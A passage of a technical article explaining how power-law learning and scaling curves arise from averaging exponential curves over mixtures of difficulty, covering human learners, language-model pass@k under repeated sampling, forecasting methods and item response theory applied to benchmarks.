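The gamma function, Γ, extends factorials to numbers that are not whole, and here it just makes the total probability equal 1. The mean rate is as. To find the average error, multiply each learner's error probability by the density of learners with that rate, and add up over all rates:

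average error = ∫ e^(−λt) f(λ) dλ = [1/(Γ(a) s^a)] ∫ λ^(a−1) e^(−λ(t + 1/s)) dλ

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. The two exponentials have combined into one, so the second integral has a standard form: ∫ λ^(a−1) e^(−cλ) dλ equals Γ(a)/c^a for any positive c. In this case c = t + 1/s, which is the same as (1 + st)/s. Substituting this, the factors Γ(a) and s^a cancel and leave

average error = (1 + st)^(−a)

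Once st is much larger than 1, this is a power law with exponent a. The result is exact for a large population, although no individual learner follows a power law. The next table compares the population, with a = 0.5 and s = 1, to a single learner at the population's mean rate of 0.5.

| Practice time t | Average error of the population | Error of one learner at the mean rate | Mean rate among the errors that remain |
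|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 0.2 | 0.000006 | 0.02 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻²² | 0.005 |

At t = 99 the population still makes errors 10% of the time, while a learner at the mean rate would practically never make one. The last column, which weights each learner by the errors they still make, falls because fast learners soon make very few, just as short-lived isotopes soon add little to the radioactivity of fallout. By t = 99, the 11% of learners with rates below 0.01 make 84% of the remaining errors.

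Only the gamma distribution gives exactly this formula, but many other distributions give a power law after enough practice. At time t, learners with rates far above 1/t make almost no errors, while those with rates far below 1/t still get nearly everything wrong, so the average error is roughly the share of learners with rates below 1/t. If the share with rates below λ is proportional to λ^a for small λ, the average error eventually falls as 1/t^a. The rest of the distribution affects only the early part of the curve.

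Murre and Chessa give two examples, one where the rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and one where they follow the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. In both, the share of learners whose rate is below a small value is proportional to that value, so a = 1 and the average error approaches a constant divided by t.

The result fails if there are no very slow learners. Suppose the rates are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, with the same mean of 0.5. Everyone's error is then at most exp(−0.4t), so the average falls at least that fast. At t = 99, the average is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. The result also fails if some people never learn. If they make up 5% of the population, the average error levels off at 5%.

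A wide spread of rates with a small minimum is harder to detect. If the rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average error is 10% at t = 10, 1% at t = 100 and 0.1% at t = 1,000. If they are spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, it is 9.2% at t = 10, 0.38% at t = 100 and about 0.000005% at t = 1,000. The average errors are nearly the same early on, but only the first continues to follow a power law. Early data alone would not show which case applied without information about the slowest 1% of learners.

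Averages of other kinds of curve can have quite different shapes. Kornell and Bjork (2025), in *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates*, consider memories that a person can recall only while their strength is above a threshold. Suppose the strengths follow a bell curve whose centre starts two standard deviations above the threshold, and every memory weakens by one standard deviation a day. The person can then recall 98% of the memories at the start, and 84%, 50%, 16% and 2% on the next four days. The average follows an S-shaped curve, although each memory is forgotten at a single moment. Forgetting is slow at first because few memories start just above the threshold.

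### Rare situations and other causes

A power law can also come from the tasks a single learner meets, without any differences between people. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) describes a learner who meets one situation after another and masters each the first time it occurs. The error is the probability that the next situation is new. A mechanic who can repair any fault they have seen before would be such a learner. If there are K equally common faults, the chance that the next one is new after D repairs is (1 − 1/K)^D, or roughly exp(−D/K), so the mechanic's learning curve is exponential.

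Real faults are seldom equally common. Suppose the k-th most common fault occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+β), where β is positive. Power-law frequencies of this kind are known as Zipf's law, and several theories of language-model loss start from them. After D repairs, the mechanic has probably seen the faults with frequencies well above 1/D and missed most of those with frequencies well below it. The boundary lies at a rank of about D^(1/(1+β)). All the faults beyond rank m have a combined frequency proportional to m^(−β), so the chance of meeting a new fault is proportional to

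D^(−β/(1+β))

The exponent is 1/2 when β = 1 and 1/3 when β = 0.5. With β = 1, the chance of a new fault is about 6.9% after 100 repairs, 2.2% after 1,000 and 0.7% after 10,000. With 100 equally common faults, it would be 37% after 100 repairs but 0.004% after 1,000.

The mathematics is closely related to that of the gamma mixture. A fault with frequency p remains unseen after D repairs with probability of about exp(−pD), so each fault has its own exponential curve with rate p. Rare faults correspond to slow learners. Unlike in the gamma mixture, a fault's frequency determines both how soon the mechanic learns it and how much it contributes to the error.

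Novikov finds the same pattern in neural network training. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that reduces its error fastest. In a simplified description, the error splits into independent parts that each shrink exponentially at their own rate. If these rates follow a power law and each part's share of the error is proportional to its rate, the total error again falls with exponent β/(1+β) as training steps accumulate. Differences between learners, in how often situations occur, and in how fast parts of a network's error shrink can therefore all produce curves of the same shape. Novikov concludes that one cannot infer the structure of a learning system from its learning curve.

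This is slightly too strong, since a curve can still exclude some explanations. The exponent β/(1+β) is always less than 1, while a gamma mixture can have any positive exponent, so an error rate that kept falling as 1/t² would be evidence against power-law frequencies, at least in this simple model. The model also leaves out generalisation, as Novikov acknowledges. For example, a real mechanic who has repaired one kind of leaking pump can probably repair another kind.

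A power law does not even require a mixture. Another version of Novikov's model has equally common situations, but the chance of mastering a new one falls as the learner improves. In continuous time, the error x can then follow an equation such as

dx/dt = −x³/2

Each time the error halves, the rate of improvement relative to the error falls by three quarters. Starting from x = 1, the solution is x = (1 + t)^(−1/2), which is also the average curve of the gamma population with a = 0.5 and s = 1. Even a perfectly precise measurement of the average error therefore couldn't distinguish exponential learners who differ greatly from identical learners who all slow down.

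### What individual data add

Measuring individuals would easily distinguish these two populations. At t = 99, the average error is 10% in both. If the learners are identical, each makes errors about 10% of the time, but in the gamma population, 76% of learners make errors less than 1% of the time and 9% still get more than half their answers wrong. A second test would be to follow people over time, since each person's relative rate of improvement would stay constant in the gamma population and fall if the learners are identical. To check the explanation from rare situations, one could count how often each situation occurs, calculate β, and compare the predicted exponent with the measured one.

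The researcher also has to follow the same individuals throughout. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, a 2026 study of Chinese classrooms, found that average correctness for a given pitch rose from 65.6% on the first practice to 72.7% on the thirtieth. The number of pupils fell as the practice count rose, so some of the later gain might have come from weaker pupils dropping out. The study therefore recalculated the curve using only the 17,518 practice sequences that reached thirty repetitions, 11.8% of the total.

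Even one person's curve can be an average. Someone learning a foreign language finds some words easier than others, and Murre and Chessa point out that the person's average error will follow a power law if the words' learning rates follow a gamma distribution. The same could be true of a single word if its parts are learned at different rates. A learner may also change method partway through. In alphabet arithmetic, which uses problems such as J + 7 = Q, people begin by counting through the letters and may later simply remember the answer. Rickard is testing an account based on this change against the delayed exponential. In this account, speed improves as a power law once people start remembering answers.

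Individual curves can also be too short or noisy to show which formula describes them. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (2015) compares formulas for forgetting in four people, including Hermann Ebbinghaus, who measured his own memory in the 1880s. A power function with two constants has an average R² of 0.987. A sum of two exponentials, which is itself a small mixture within one person's memory, has four constants and an average R² of 0.996. After a penalty for the extra constants, the power function does better for Ebbinghaus and the sum does better for the other three, though only narrowly for one of them.

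The ideal way to find out whether the error on a single item falls exponentially would be to test the same person on it many times without the person learning from the tests, which is nearly impossible. A trained language model can attempt a question thousands of times while its parameters stay fixed, and the same mathematics of averaging applies to its attempts at questions of different difficulty.

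## Repeated attempts at the same questions

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of experiment on five sets of problems. They gave models 10,000 attempts at each problem in GSM8K, MATH (harder mathematics problems), CodeContests (competitive programming) and a set of theorems to prove in the formal language Lean. They stopped at 250 attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from software projects, because each attempt involves many steps. Every attempt at a problem started from the same prompt, without access to earlier attempts.

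Even weak models solved many problems in this way. Pythia-160M, with only 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems on a single attempt and 57% within 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% to 56% in 250 attempts, at a time when the best single-attempt result was 43%. To describe such curves, Brown and colleagues borrowed the formula from the GPT-4 report and replaced training compute with the number of attempts:

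−log pass@k = a/k^b

They averaged over problems before taking the logarithm, as the Apple group later did. The formula fitted most of their curves well, though less exactly than scaling laws fit training loss. It clearly did not fit the curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean theorems.

The power law describes pass@k, which measures how often at least one of k attempts is correct. For a user to get the right answer, someone still has to pick it out. Lean proofs and computer programs can be checked automatically, but most mathematics answers cannot. On MATH, pass@k for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the usual ways of choosing one answer, such as taking the most common, improved much less, with the largest gain being from 40.50% to 41.41%.

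### Estimating pass@k

Suppose a model makes n attempts at an item and c of them succeed. If we pick k of the n attempts at random, the chance that none of them is a success is (n−c choose k)/(n choose k), where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things from n. The estimate of pass@k for the item is therefore

1 − (n−c choose k)/(n choose k)

and the benchmark's pass@k is the average over items. Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator in 2021, and nearly all later work uses it.

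With one success in ten attempts, for example, the estimate of pass@5 is 50%, because five attempts chosen at random from the ten have an even chance of including the success. A more obvious method takes the success rate to be 0.1 and calculates 1 − 0.9⁵, which is 41%. Its estimates are too low on average, because errors in the estimated success rate don't cancel when we raise the failure rate to a power.

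The estimator only works for k up to n, so a curve that reaches k = 10,000 requires at least 10,000 attempts at every item. Also, every point on an item's curve comes from the same count c.

### Exponential items and a power-law average

If a model solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. This probability falls exponentially with k rather than as a power law, and so does the negative logarithm of the question's pass@k once k is large enough.

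Using Brown and colleagues' data, Schaeffer and colleagues plotted separate curves for each of 128 MATH problems, for seven Pythia models. Each problem's curve fell exponentially, while the average over problems followed a power law. The exponential curves follow from the independence of the attempts, which the experiment guaranteed, so they aren't really a discovery about language models. But because each problem's curve is exponential, the power law can only come from the way success rates vary across problems.

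The next table compares a single question with a success rate of 0.1 to a large set of questions whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. After k attempts, the set's average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)^k over success rates p from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1).

| Attempts k | Failure rate, item with p = 0.1 | Average failure rate, p spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Share of the set's failures from items with p below 0.01 |
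|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.0099 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0.0010 | over 99.9% |

At 100 attempts, the single item fails about 0.003% of the time and the set about 1% of the time (1/101), although the typical item in the set is much easier. By then, most of the set's failures come from the 1% of items with success rates below 0.01. Beyond 100 attempts, the set's failure rate falls about tenfold for every tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

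### The two theorems

Schaeffer and colleagues proved which distributions of success rates produce this effect. Suppose the density of success rates across items, f(p), behaves like c·p^(b−1) for small p, where c and b are positive constants.

1. The average failure rate after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k f(p) over all success rates.
2. When k is large, items with p well above 1/k contribute almost nothing, because the model has nearly always solved them by then. For the remaining items, (1 − p)^k is very close to e^(−kp).
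3. These items all have small p, so we can replace f(p) with c·p^(b−1). This leaves the same integral as for the gamma mixture of learners, and it equals cΓ(b)/k^b.
4. Once the failure rate is small, it is nearly equal to −log pass@k. Therefore −log pass@k approaches cΓ(b)/k^b, a power law with exponent b.

If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the density is 1 everywhere, so b and c are both 1 and the result is 1/k, which matches the table.

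The other theorem is the converse. If −log pass@k approaches a/k^b as k grows, the density must approach a·p^(b−1)/Γ(b) near zero. As k grows, pass@k depends on ever smaller values of p, so a power law that holds for all large k fixes the density at all small p. The proof assumes that no items have a success rate of exactly zero and that the density behaves regularly near zero, without wild oscillations.

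The stated condition that the density be continuous down to p = 0 is too strict. When b is less than 1, as it is in every case Schaeffer and colleagues report, the density is infinite at zero. An older result, Karamata's Tauberian theorem, avoids this problem by using the share of items with success rates below x instead of the density. The average failure rate approaches a/k^b for large k if and only if this share approaches a·x^b/Γ(b + 1) for small x.

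With b = 0.35, dividing a success rate x by ten divides the share of items below it by only 2.2. If 10% of items have success rates below 0.01, about 4.5% have success rates below 0.001 and 2% below 0.0001, so a substantial share of the hard items are much harder still.

Having many hard items is not enough to produce a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also analyzed a density proportional to 1/p between two positive limits, where p is the probability of success on one attempt. This density has as many items between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. If the lower limit is 0.001, the average failure rate falls slowly up to about a thousand attempts and then exponentially, because no item has a success probability below 0.001.

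### What the Pythia data show

To compare the theory with data, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution with three constants to each Pythia model's success rates on the 128 problems. One constant sets the highest possible success rate, which for most of their models was only about 0.01 or 0.1. Their estimates of the exponent b from the fitted distribution agreed closely with those from the slope of the pass@k curve on log-log axes. The slopes range from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest, so halving −log pass@k takes about 36 times as many attempts for the smallest and 6.5 times for the largest. Since all the models attempted the same problems, the distribution's tail must depend on the model as well as on the benchmark.

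The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates come from the same counts of successes. If the attempts are independent, the distribution of success rates determines the pass@k curve, so the comparison mainly tests whether the chosen distribution fits the counts. A case without a power law is more informative. In tests of whether repeated attempts could get past models' safety training, the curve for the one model with no tail of very hard items fell faster than any power law.

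The theorems also apply only when pass@k is close to 1, and Pythia-160M's pass@k was only 57% after 10,000 attempts. While successes are still rare, pass@k is roughly k times the average success rate, whatever the shape of the distribution's tail. The straight lines in the published plots include this early range, so the theorems alone don't explain them.

An earlier model by Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, helps here, because it gives a formula for the whole curve. Levi assumed that success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1, with density proportional to p^(b−1)(1 − p)^(u−1). The constant b controls the supply of hard items and u the supply of easy ones. Averaging over items gives

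pass@k = M × [1 − Γ(u + b)Γ(k + u) / (Γ(u)Γ(k + u + b))]

where M is the highest pass@k that the model can ever reach. For large k, the fraction in the brackets becomes a constant divided by k^b, as the theorems require. Levi fitted this formula to several of Brown and colleagues' curves and found that b was typically about 0.35, with u between 2 and 20. The next table uses b = 0.35, u = 5 and M = 1.

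| Attempts k | pass@k | −log pass@k | Exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 2.73 | |
| 10 | 33% | 1.11 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 66% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 0.166 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 93% | 0.071 | 0.37 |

On log-log axes, these five points lie close to a straight line from the first attempt onwards, although the curve is a true power law only at its end. A line fitted through all five has a slope of 0.40, steeper than the final exponent of 0.35. A mixture of question difficulties can therefore produce an approximate power law well before the theorems apply, but the fitted exponent is not exactly that of the tail.

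### An alternative with equally hard items

Levi also showed that a quite different assumption can fit the same curves. In this version every item has the same failure probability q, but the attempts are correlated, so each new one adds less than the one before. The i-th attempt is worth only 1/i^κ of an independent attempt, where κ is a constant. If κ = 1, then k attempts are worth about log k + 0.58 independent ones, and the chance that they all fail is proportional to

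q^(log k) = k^(−log(1/q))

This is a power law with exponent log(1/q), even though all items are equally hard. An exponent of 0.35 would require a failure probability q of about 0.70. With κ adjusted for each model, Levi's curves match the data well when k is large.

The pass@k curve cannot exclude this alternative, but other facts about the experiment can. Brown and colleagues generated the attempts independently, and their models' success rates varied greatly between questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 84 of the 128 GSM8K questions on more than three quarters of its attempts, and five of them on a tenth or less. Levi presents the correlated version only as an effective description. It may partly restate the mixture of difficulties, since attempts at a randomly chosen question do look correlated to someone who doesn't know how hard it is and so should expect another failure after seeing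 a hundred.

In principle, one could also calculate the distribution of difficulty from the curve. Levi points out that the average failure rate is a Laplace transform of that distribution, and Laplace transforms can be inverted. But small errors in the curve can become large errors in the distribution, so counting successes on each question is more reliable.

### Forecasting from fewer attempts

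If the distribution of success rates determines the curve, one can forecast pass@k by estimating that distribution from a modest number of attempts. But an item with a success rate well below 1/n will probably show no successes in n attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore chose a distribution that puts the right number of items in this unmeasured range, without trying to determine each item's rate. On artificial data with a known exponent, their method's relative error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a straight line to the pass@k curve. To reach the same accuracy, it needed between a hundred and ten thousand times fewer attempts.

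Several of the same researchers later found faults in both methods, which they describe in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary line fitting assumes that the points on a pass@k curve are independent and equally noisy, but they are all calculated from the same counts, and some are much noisier than others. With few attempts per item, the line is also fitted to small values of k, where the curve may not yet have reached its final exponent. The earlier distribution method sorted the estimated success rates into bins, which introduced a bias. In a simulation with 10,000 items, evenly spread success rates and 100 attempts per item, it placed too many items near zero.

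Kazdan and colleagues fit a Beta distribution directly to the counts instead. If success rates follow a Beta distribution with constants b and u, the probability of s successes in n attempts is

(n choose s) × B(s + b, n − s + u) / B(b, u)

where B is the beta function, B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). They choose the b and u that make the observed counts most probable. This method distinguishes an item with no successes in ten attempts from one with none in a thousand, although the estimated success rate is zero for both.

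Because the formula allows a different n for each item, they can also make more attempts at hard items. They always choose an item with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by the fewest attempts. They support this method with a calculation for a simpler estimator, in which the best number of attempts at an item is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)). That expression is largest at p = 1/(2k), so the most useful items for predicting pass@1,000 are those that the model solves about once in 2,000 attempts. Items that it solves a quarter or three quarters of the time add almost nothing to the prediction.

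Kazdan and colleagues predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 from roughly one to a hundred attempts per item. They checked the predictions against 10,000 real attempts per item on MATH, CodeContests and a third benchmark. Their method came closest to the true values across models and benchmarks. The straight-line fits sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%, and the older distribution method consistently predicted too few successes at large k. It was difficult to tell how much of the improvement on the real data came from concentrating on hard items, but doing so clearly helped on artificial data with one very hard item among many easy ones.

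These forecasts are better evidence for the mixture explanation than the matching exponents, because they cover values of k beyond the data used for the fit. They still assume that a benchmark's success rates roughly follow a Beta distribution. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that if the rates don't, the forecast will converge to the wrong value even with unlimited attempts. They also could not test success rates below about 1 in 10,000.

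### The cost of very hard items

A model needs an average of 1/p attempts to solve an item with success rate p. Averaged over a mixture whose exponent b is 1 or less, this number is infinite, because a few extremely hard items outweigh all the rest. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that stays on each problem until it succeeds and only then moves to the next. When b is below 1, the number of problems solved grows as the total number of attempts raised to the power b. With b = 0.35, ten times as many attempts solve only 2.2 times as many problems.

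Their alternative is to make one attempt at every problem, remove the solved ones, and repeat. With a very large supply of problems, the number solved grows in proportion to the budget, and they prove that no other fixed number of attempts per round does better. When they applied both strategies to Brown and colleagues' SWE-bench Lite data, theirs needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts to solve the same number of problems.

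The rounds also show the effect of the mixture. If all problems were equally hard, the model would solve the same fraction of the remaining ones in every round. In a Beta mixture, the expected fraction after n rounds is b/(b + u + n), which falls roughly as b/n because the model tends to solve the easy problems first. The model doesn't change between rounds, so the decline must come from the problems that remain. Meir and colleagues used this decline over the first fifteen rounds to estimate b at 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B on the 164 programming tasks of HumanEval. The slope of the ordinary failure curve at large k gave the same value.

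### Where the power law must end

The theorems assume a continuous distribution with success rates arbitrarily close to zero. A real benchmark has a finite number of items. After enough attempts, almost all the remaining failures come from the hardest item the model can solve, and the failure rate falls exponentially. For example, suppose a benchmark has 100 items with success rates of 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on up to 0.995. After 100 attempts, the average failure rate is 0.95%, close to the 0.99% for a continuous uniform distribution. After 1,000 attempts it is 0.007%, compared with 0.1% for the continuous distribution.

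The power law lasts much longer when the exponent is small. If the share of items with success rates below x is about x^b, the hardest of 128 items should have a success rate of roughly 128^(−1/b). This is 1 in 128 for b = 1, but about 1 in a million for b = 0.35. In the second case, an experiment with 10,000 attempts per item would end well before the curve becomes exponential. Even so, very few items determine the end of a measured curve. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98.44% on MATH, which corresponds to 126 of 128 problems, so the final failure rate comes from two unsolved problems.

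Items that a model can never solve, like people who never learn, make the failure rate level off above zero. Levi's constant M allows for this. Over a limited range, unsolvable items flatten the curve, while the lack of extremely hard solvable items steepens it, so the two departures from the power law could partly cancel out.

It is hard to know whether a success rate is exactly zero. A model that picks words at random, with no word excluded, has some tiny chance of producing any answer that fits within its length limit. If it fails all 10,000 attempts at a question, we know only that its success rate is probably below about 0.0003. All the Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests, which Brown and colleagues tentatively attribute to a lack of code in the models' training data. The test conditions can also make some items impossible. For CodeContests, they excluded the least likely words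 at each step, and for the Lean theorems they limited proofs to 200 tokens, which rules out any theorem that needs a longer proof.

The floor in a pass@k curve may reflect mistakes in the benchmark's answer key as well as the model's limits. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of the 128 GSM8K problems within 10,000 attempts, and the official answer to the remaining problem was wrong. The smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct occasionally gave that wrong answer and was marked correct.

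### Why success rates have this distribution

Given the theorems, explaining the curve requires explaining why the share of items with success rates below x falls as a power of x. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures. One is that benchmark designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty so that they are not all too easy or all too hard. The other is that researchers are more likely to study and report cases with a neat power law. A varied benchmark makes a mixture more likely, but variety alone doesn't produce the required tail, as the density proportional to 1/p shows.

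An item's difficulty can be measured by −log p, where p is its success rate. If the share of items with difficulty above d decays exponentially, in proportion to e^(−bd), then the share with success rates below x is proportional to x^b. In a simple model with this property, items need different numbers of steps. Suppose that each extra step halves the chance of success and that, of the items needing at least a given number of steps, 80% need at least one more. Dividing log 0.8 by log 0.5 gives an exponent of about 0.32, close to the values that Levi and Meir and colleagues found. These numbers were chosen to produce a close match, so the example is only an illustration, but counting the steps in real items could test such a model.

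Some rare successes may be lucky guesses, because grading on GSM8K and MATH checks only the final answer, which can be a small whole number. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's successful solutions to GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in more than 90%, including most of those for problems that it rarely solved. The same may not be true of Pythia-160M on MATH, since the model is far weaker and the problems are harder. If many of its successes were guesses, the tail of its distribution would partly measure how easy each answer is to guess. Reading a sample of its rare successes would show whether they were guesses.

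## Question difficulty and training compute

In the analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, each item's curve follows from the independence of the attempts. Training compute offers no such guarantee, because models trained with different amounts of compute are different models. A model trained with more compute may solve an item slightly more often than one trained with less, may suddenly solve it every time, or may even solve it less often. To explain the compute curve as a mixture of difficulties, we therefore need to know both how success on a single item changes with compute and how difficulty varies between items.

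### Sharp thresholds

The simplest assumption is that each item has a compute threshold, T, and that a model solves the item if it was trained with more compute than T and fails it otherwise. Accuracy at compute C is then the share of items with thresholds below C, which is the cumulative distribution of T. If a benchmark had four items with thresholds of 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOPs, a model trained with 10²² FLOPs would solve the first three and score 75%.

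This assumption explains nothing by itself, because some distribution of thresholds can reproduce any curve that rises steadily from 0 to 1. The log-accuracy law requires one distribution in particular:

share of items with T ≤ C = exp(−A/C^α)

This is a Fréchet distribution. In terms of log compute, it is a Gumbel distribution, which has the same formula as the Gompertz curve. The Apple group's fitted constants imply roughly these thresholds, in FLOPs, after correcting ARC-Easy for guessing.

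| Share of items with lower thresholds | ARC-Easy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| 50% | 8 × 10²⁰ | 10²² |
| 90% | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 99% | 10³¹ | 10²⁷ |

The distribution is very lopsided. On ARC-Easy, solving 50% of the items takes several hundred times as much compute as solving 10%, and solving 90% takes nearly 30,000 times as much as solving 50%. The largest Apple models used about 4 × 10²² FLOPs, so the last two rows are extrapolations. It is hard to believe that one school science question in a hundred needs 10³¹ FLOPs, although a few may be unsolvable because the answer key is wrong.

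### Items as hard as their hardest requirement

A Fréchet distribution can arise if an item is as hard as the hardest of many requirements. Suppose that an item requires n separate pieces of knowledge or skill, and that models acquire each one at its own threshold compute. The item's threshold is the largest of these n thresholds. Suppose also that the share of requirements with thresholds above C falls as c/C^α when C is large. If the requirements are independent, the chance that a model meets all n of them is

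(1 − c/C^α)^n ≈ exp(−nc/C^α)

This is the log-accuracy law with A = nc. The approximation is good even when n is fairly small. For example, if an item needs ten requirements and a model lacks 10% of all requirements, the model has all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, compared with 37% from the formula.

The thresholds of the requirements don't have to follow an exact power law. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reviews the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which concerns the largest of many independent draws from one distribution. If the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution must be a Fréchet, a Gumbel or a Weibull. Log thresholds lead to a Gumbel distribution if they have an exponential tail or follow a bell curve. With a bell curve, however, α increases slowly with the number of requirements, so the curves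 for items with more requirements would rise more steeply as well as later. With an exponential tail, α is the exponent of that tail, which the argument takes as given. The hardest-requirement model therefore explains the shape of the accuracy curve better than its exponent.

In *DecompRL*, Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026) interpret repeated attempts similarly. They treat an item with single-attempt success rate p as needing 1/p attempts, which replaces the gradual rise in its chance of being solved with a sharp threshold. If −log pass@k equals a/k^b, the difficulty −log p must then have a Gumbel distribution. They suggest imagining several hidden dimensions of difficulty, the largest of which determines how hard the problem is. The threshold approximation has little effect on the tail. It gives a·x^b as the share of items with success rates below a small x, and the exact share is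 about 12% larger when b = 0.35.

Decugis and colleagues discuss only attempts, and they offer the hidden dimensions as an interpretation without testing it. Applying this interpretation to training compute is an inference that needs its own evidence, though in one respect it fits compute better than attempts. If a single attempt must meet several independent requirements, the probabilities of meeting them multiply, so difficulties measured by −log p add up and the largest does not decide the outcome alone. With training thresholds, the highest one does decide the outcome, because a model that has passed it has passed them all.

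The formula (1 − c/C^α)^n also describes an error-decay process in which an answer takes n steps and each step goes wrong with probability c/C^α. If difficulty thresholds are sharp, a given model always solves some items and never solves the others, whereas in the error-decay process it solves every item with the same probability. Ten attempts at each item would usually be enough to distinguish these extremes.

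Both versions assume that every item has about the same number of requirements or steps. If the number varies between items and follows an exponential distribution with mean N, the average accuracy is

1/(1 + Nc/C^α)

This is a logistic curve in log compute. Whether a Gompertz or a logistic curve fits a benchmark better could therefore depend on how much its questions vary in what they require.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

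Real benchmark questions rarely have sharp thresholds. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) lists each task's results in order of model size and finds that most tasks improve steadily. The patterns differ too much for one formula to fit every task in a benchmark, so the study groups tasks that improve in similar ways.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for human tests, can describe gradual items. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

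p = σ(d(θ − z)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Here θ is the ability of the test taker, z is the difficulty of the item, and d is its discrimination. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes discrimination as the rate at which a correct answer becomes more likely as ability rises. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73% if d = 1 and 95% if d = 3. As d increases, the curve approaches a sharp threshold.

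The Rasch model is a simpler version in which all items have the same discrimination. A more complex version, which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) also fits, adds a guessing rate g for each item, so that p = g + (1 − g)σ(d(θ − z)). The Apple group's correction for lucky guesses assumes the same relation, but with one g for the whole benchmark.

The scale of ability has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every discrimination.

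*Item Response Scaling Laws* applies the theory to 6,612 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. The models have 4 million to 1 billion parameters and come from training runs on 25 data mixtures. They answered 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers scored each answer by the probability the model gave to the correct choice, rather than marking it right or wrong. In simulations, these probabilities let them estimate question difficulty accurately from just two models, while right-or-wrong scores required at least 64.

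On all ten benchmarks, estimated ability rose roughly linearly with log compute:

θ ≈ a ln C + b

The constants depend on the training data and the benchmark. Each line is based on at most fourteen model sizes. The researchers used only the final checkpoint of each because they could not accurately assign a compute value to unfinished runs.

If ability grows this way, each item's success probability is a logistic curve in log compute. Once a model's ability is well above an item's difficulty, its chance of failing is about e^(−d(θ − z)), which falls as C^(−ad). Each item's failure probability therefore follows a power law at high compute, even without any mixture of items.

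### How well the abilities predict

The researchers estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from models trained on five of the data mixtures. For the other twenty, they estimated each model's ability from 50 questions per benchmark. They then used small models to predict which of two data mixtures would produce the more accurate billion-parameter model. The method matched the best conventional forecasts on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge). It beat the alternatives on four other benchmarks, but yielded no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

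Another experiment bears more directly on the mixture explanation. The researchers split each benchmark into easy and hard items, estimated every checkpoint's ability from the easy items alone, and used those estimates to predict the accuracy curve for the hard ones. The predictions were close. Abilities estimated from ARC-Easy also predicted the curve for ARC-Challenge, and the ability estimates from the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.99. One would expect these results if a single ability determined success on items of different difficulty. However, the difficulties of the hard items came from other models of the same sizes, so the experiment does not show that the relationship holds for larger models.

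The study attributes the three failures to benchmarks whose items are too similar in difficulty. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.29 on HellaSwag, compared with 0.55 on ARC-Challenge. If HellaSwag's items really are almost equally hard, its accuracy curve should look much like a single item's, which is logistic in log compute like the curve Bu and colleagues fitted, and differences in difficulty would explain little of its shape. The measured difficulties may be misleading, though, because they are based on the length-adjusted probability of the right answer's text, and a model can give the right answer a low probability but the wrong ones even lower probabilities.

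Questions can also cluster at the extremes of difficulty, as *STEM* (2025) reports for six benchmarks. On these benchmarks, medium-sized models scored above the expected scaling trend, and small and large models scored below it.

### When difficulty sets the exponent

The exponent of the average curve follows from the model in a few steps, though *Item Response Scaling Laws* does not derive it. Let θ = a ln C, with the constant b absorbed into the difficulties, and let every item have the same discrimination d. Let the share of items harder than z fall as Ke^(−λz) for large z, so that a smaller λ means a heavier tail of hard items.

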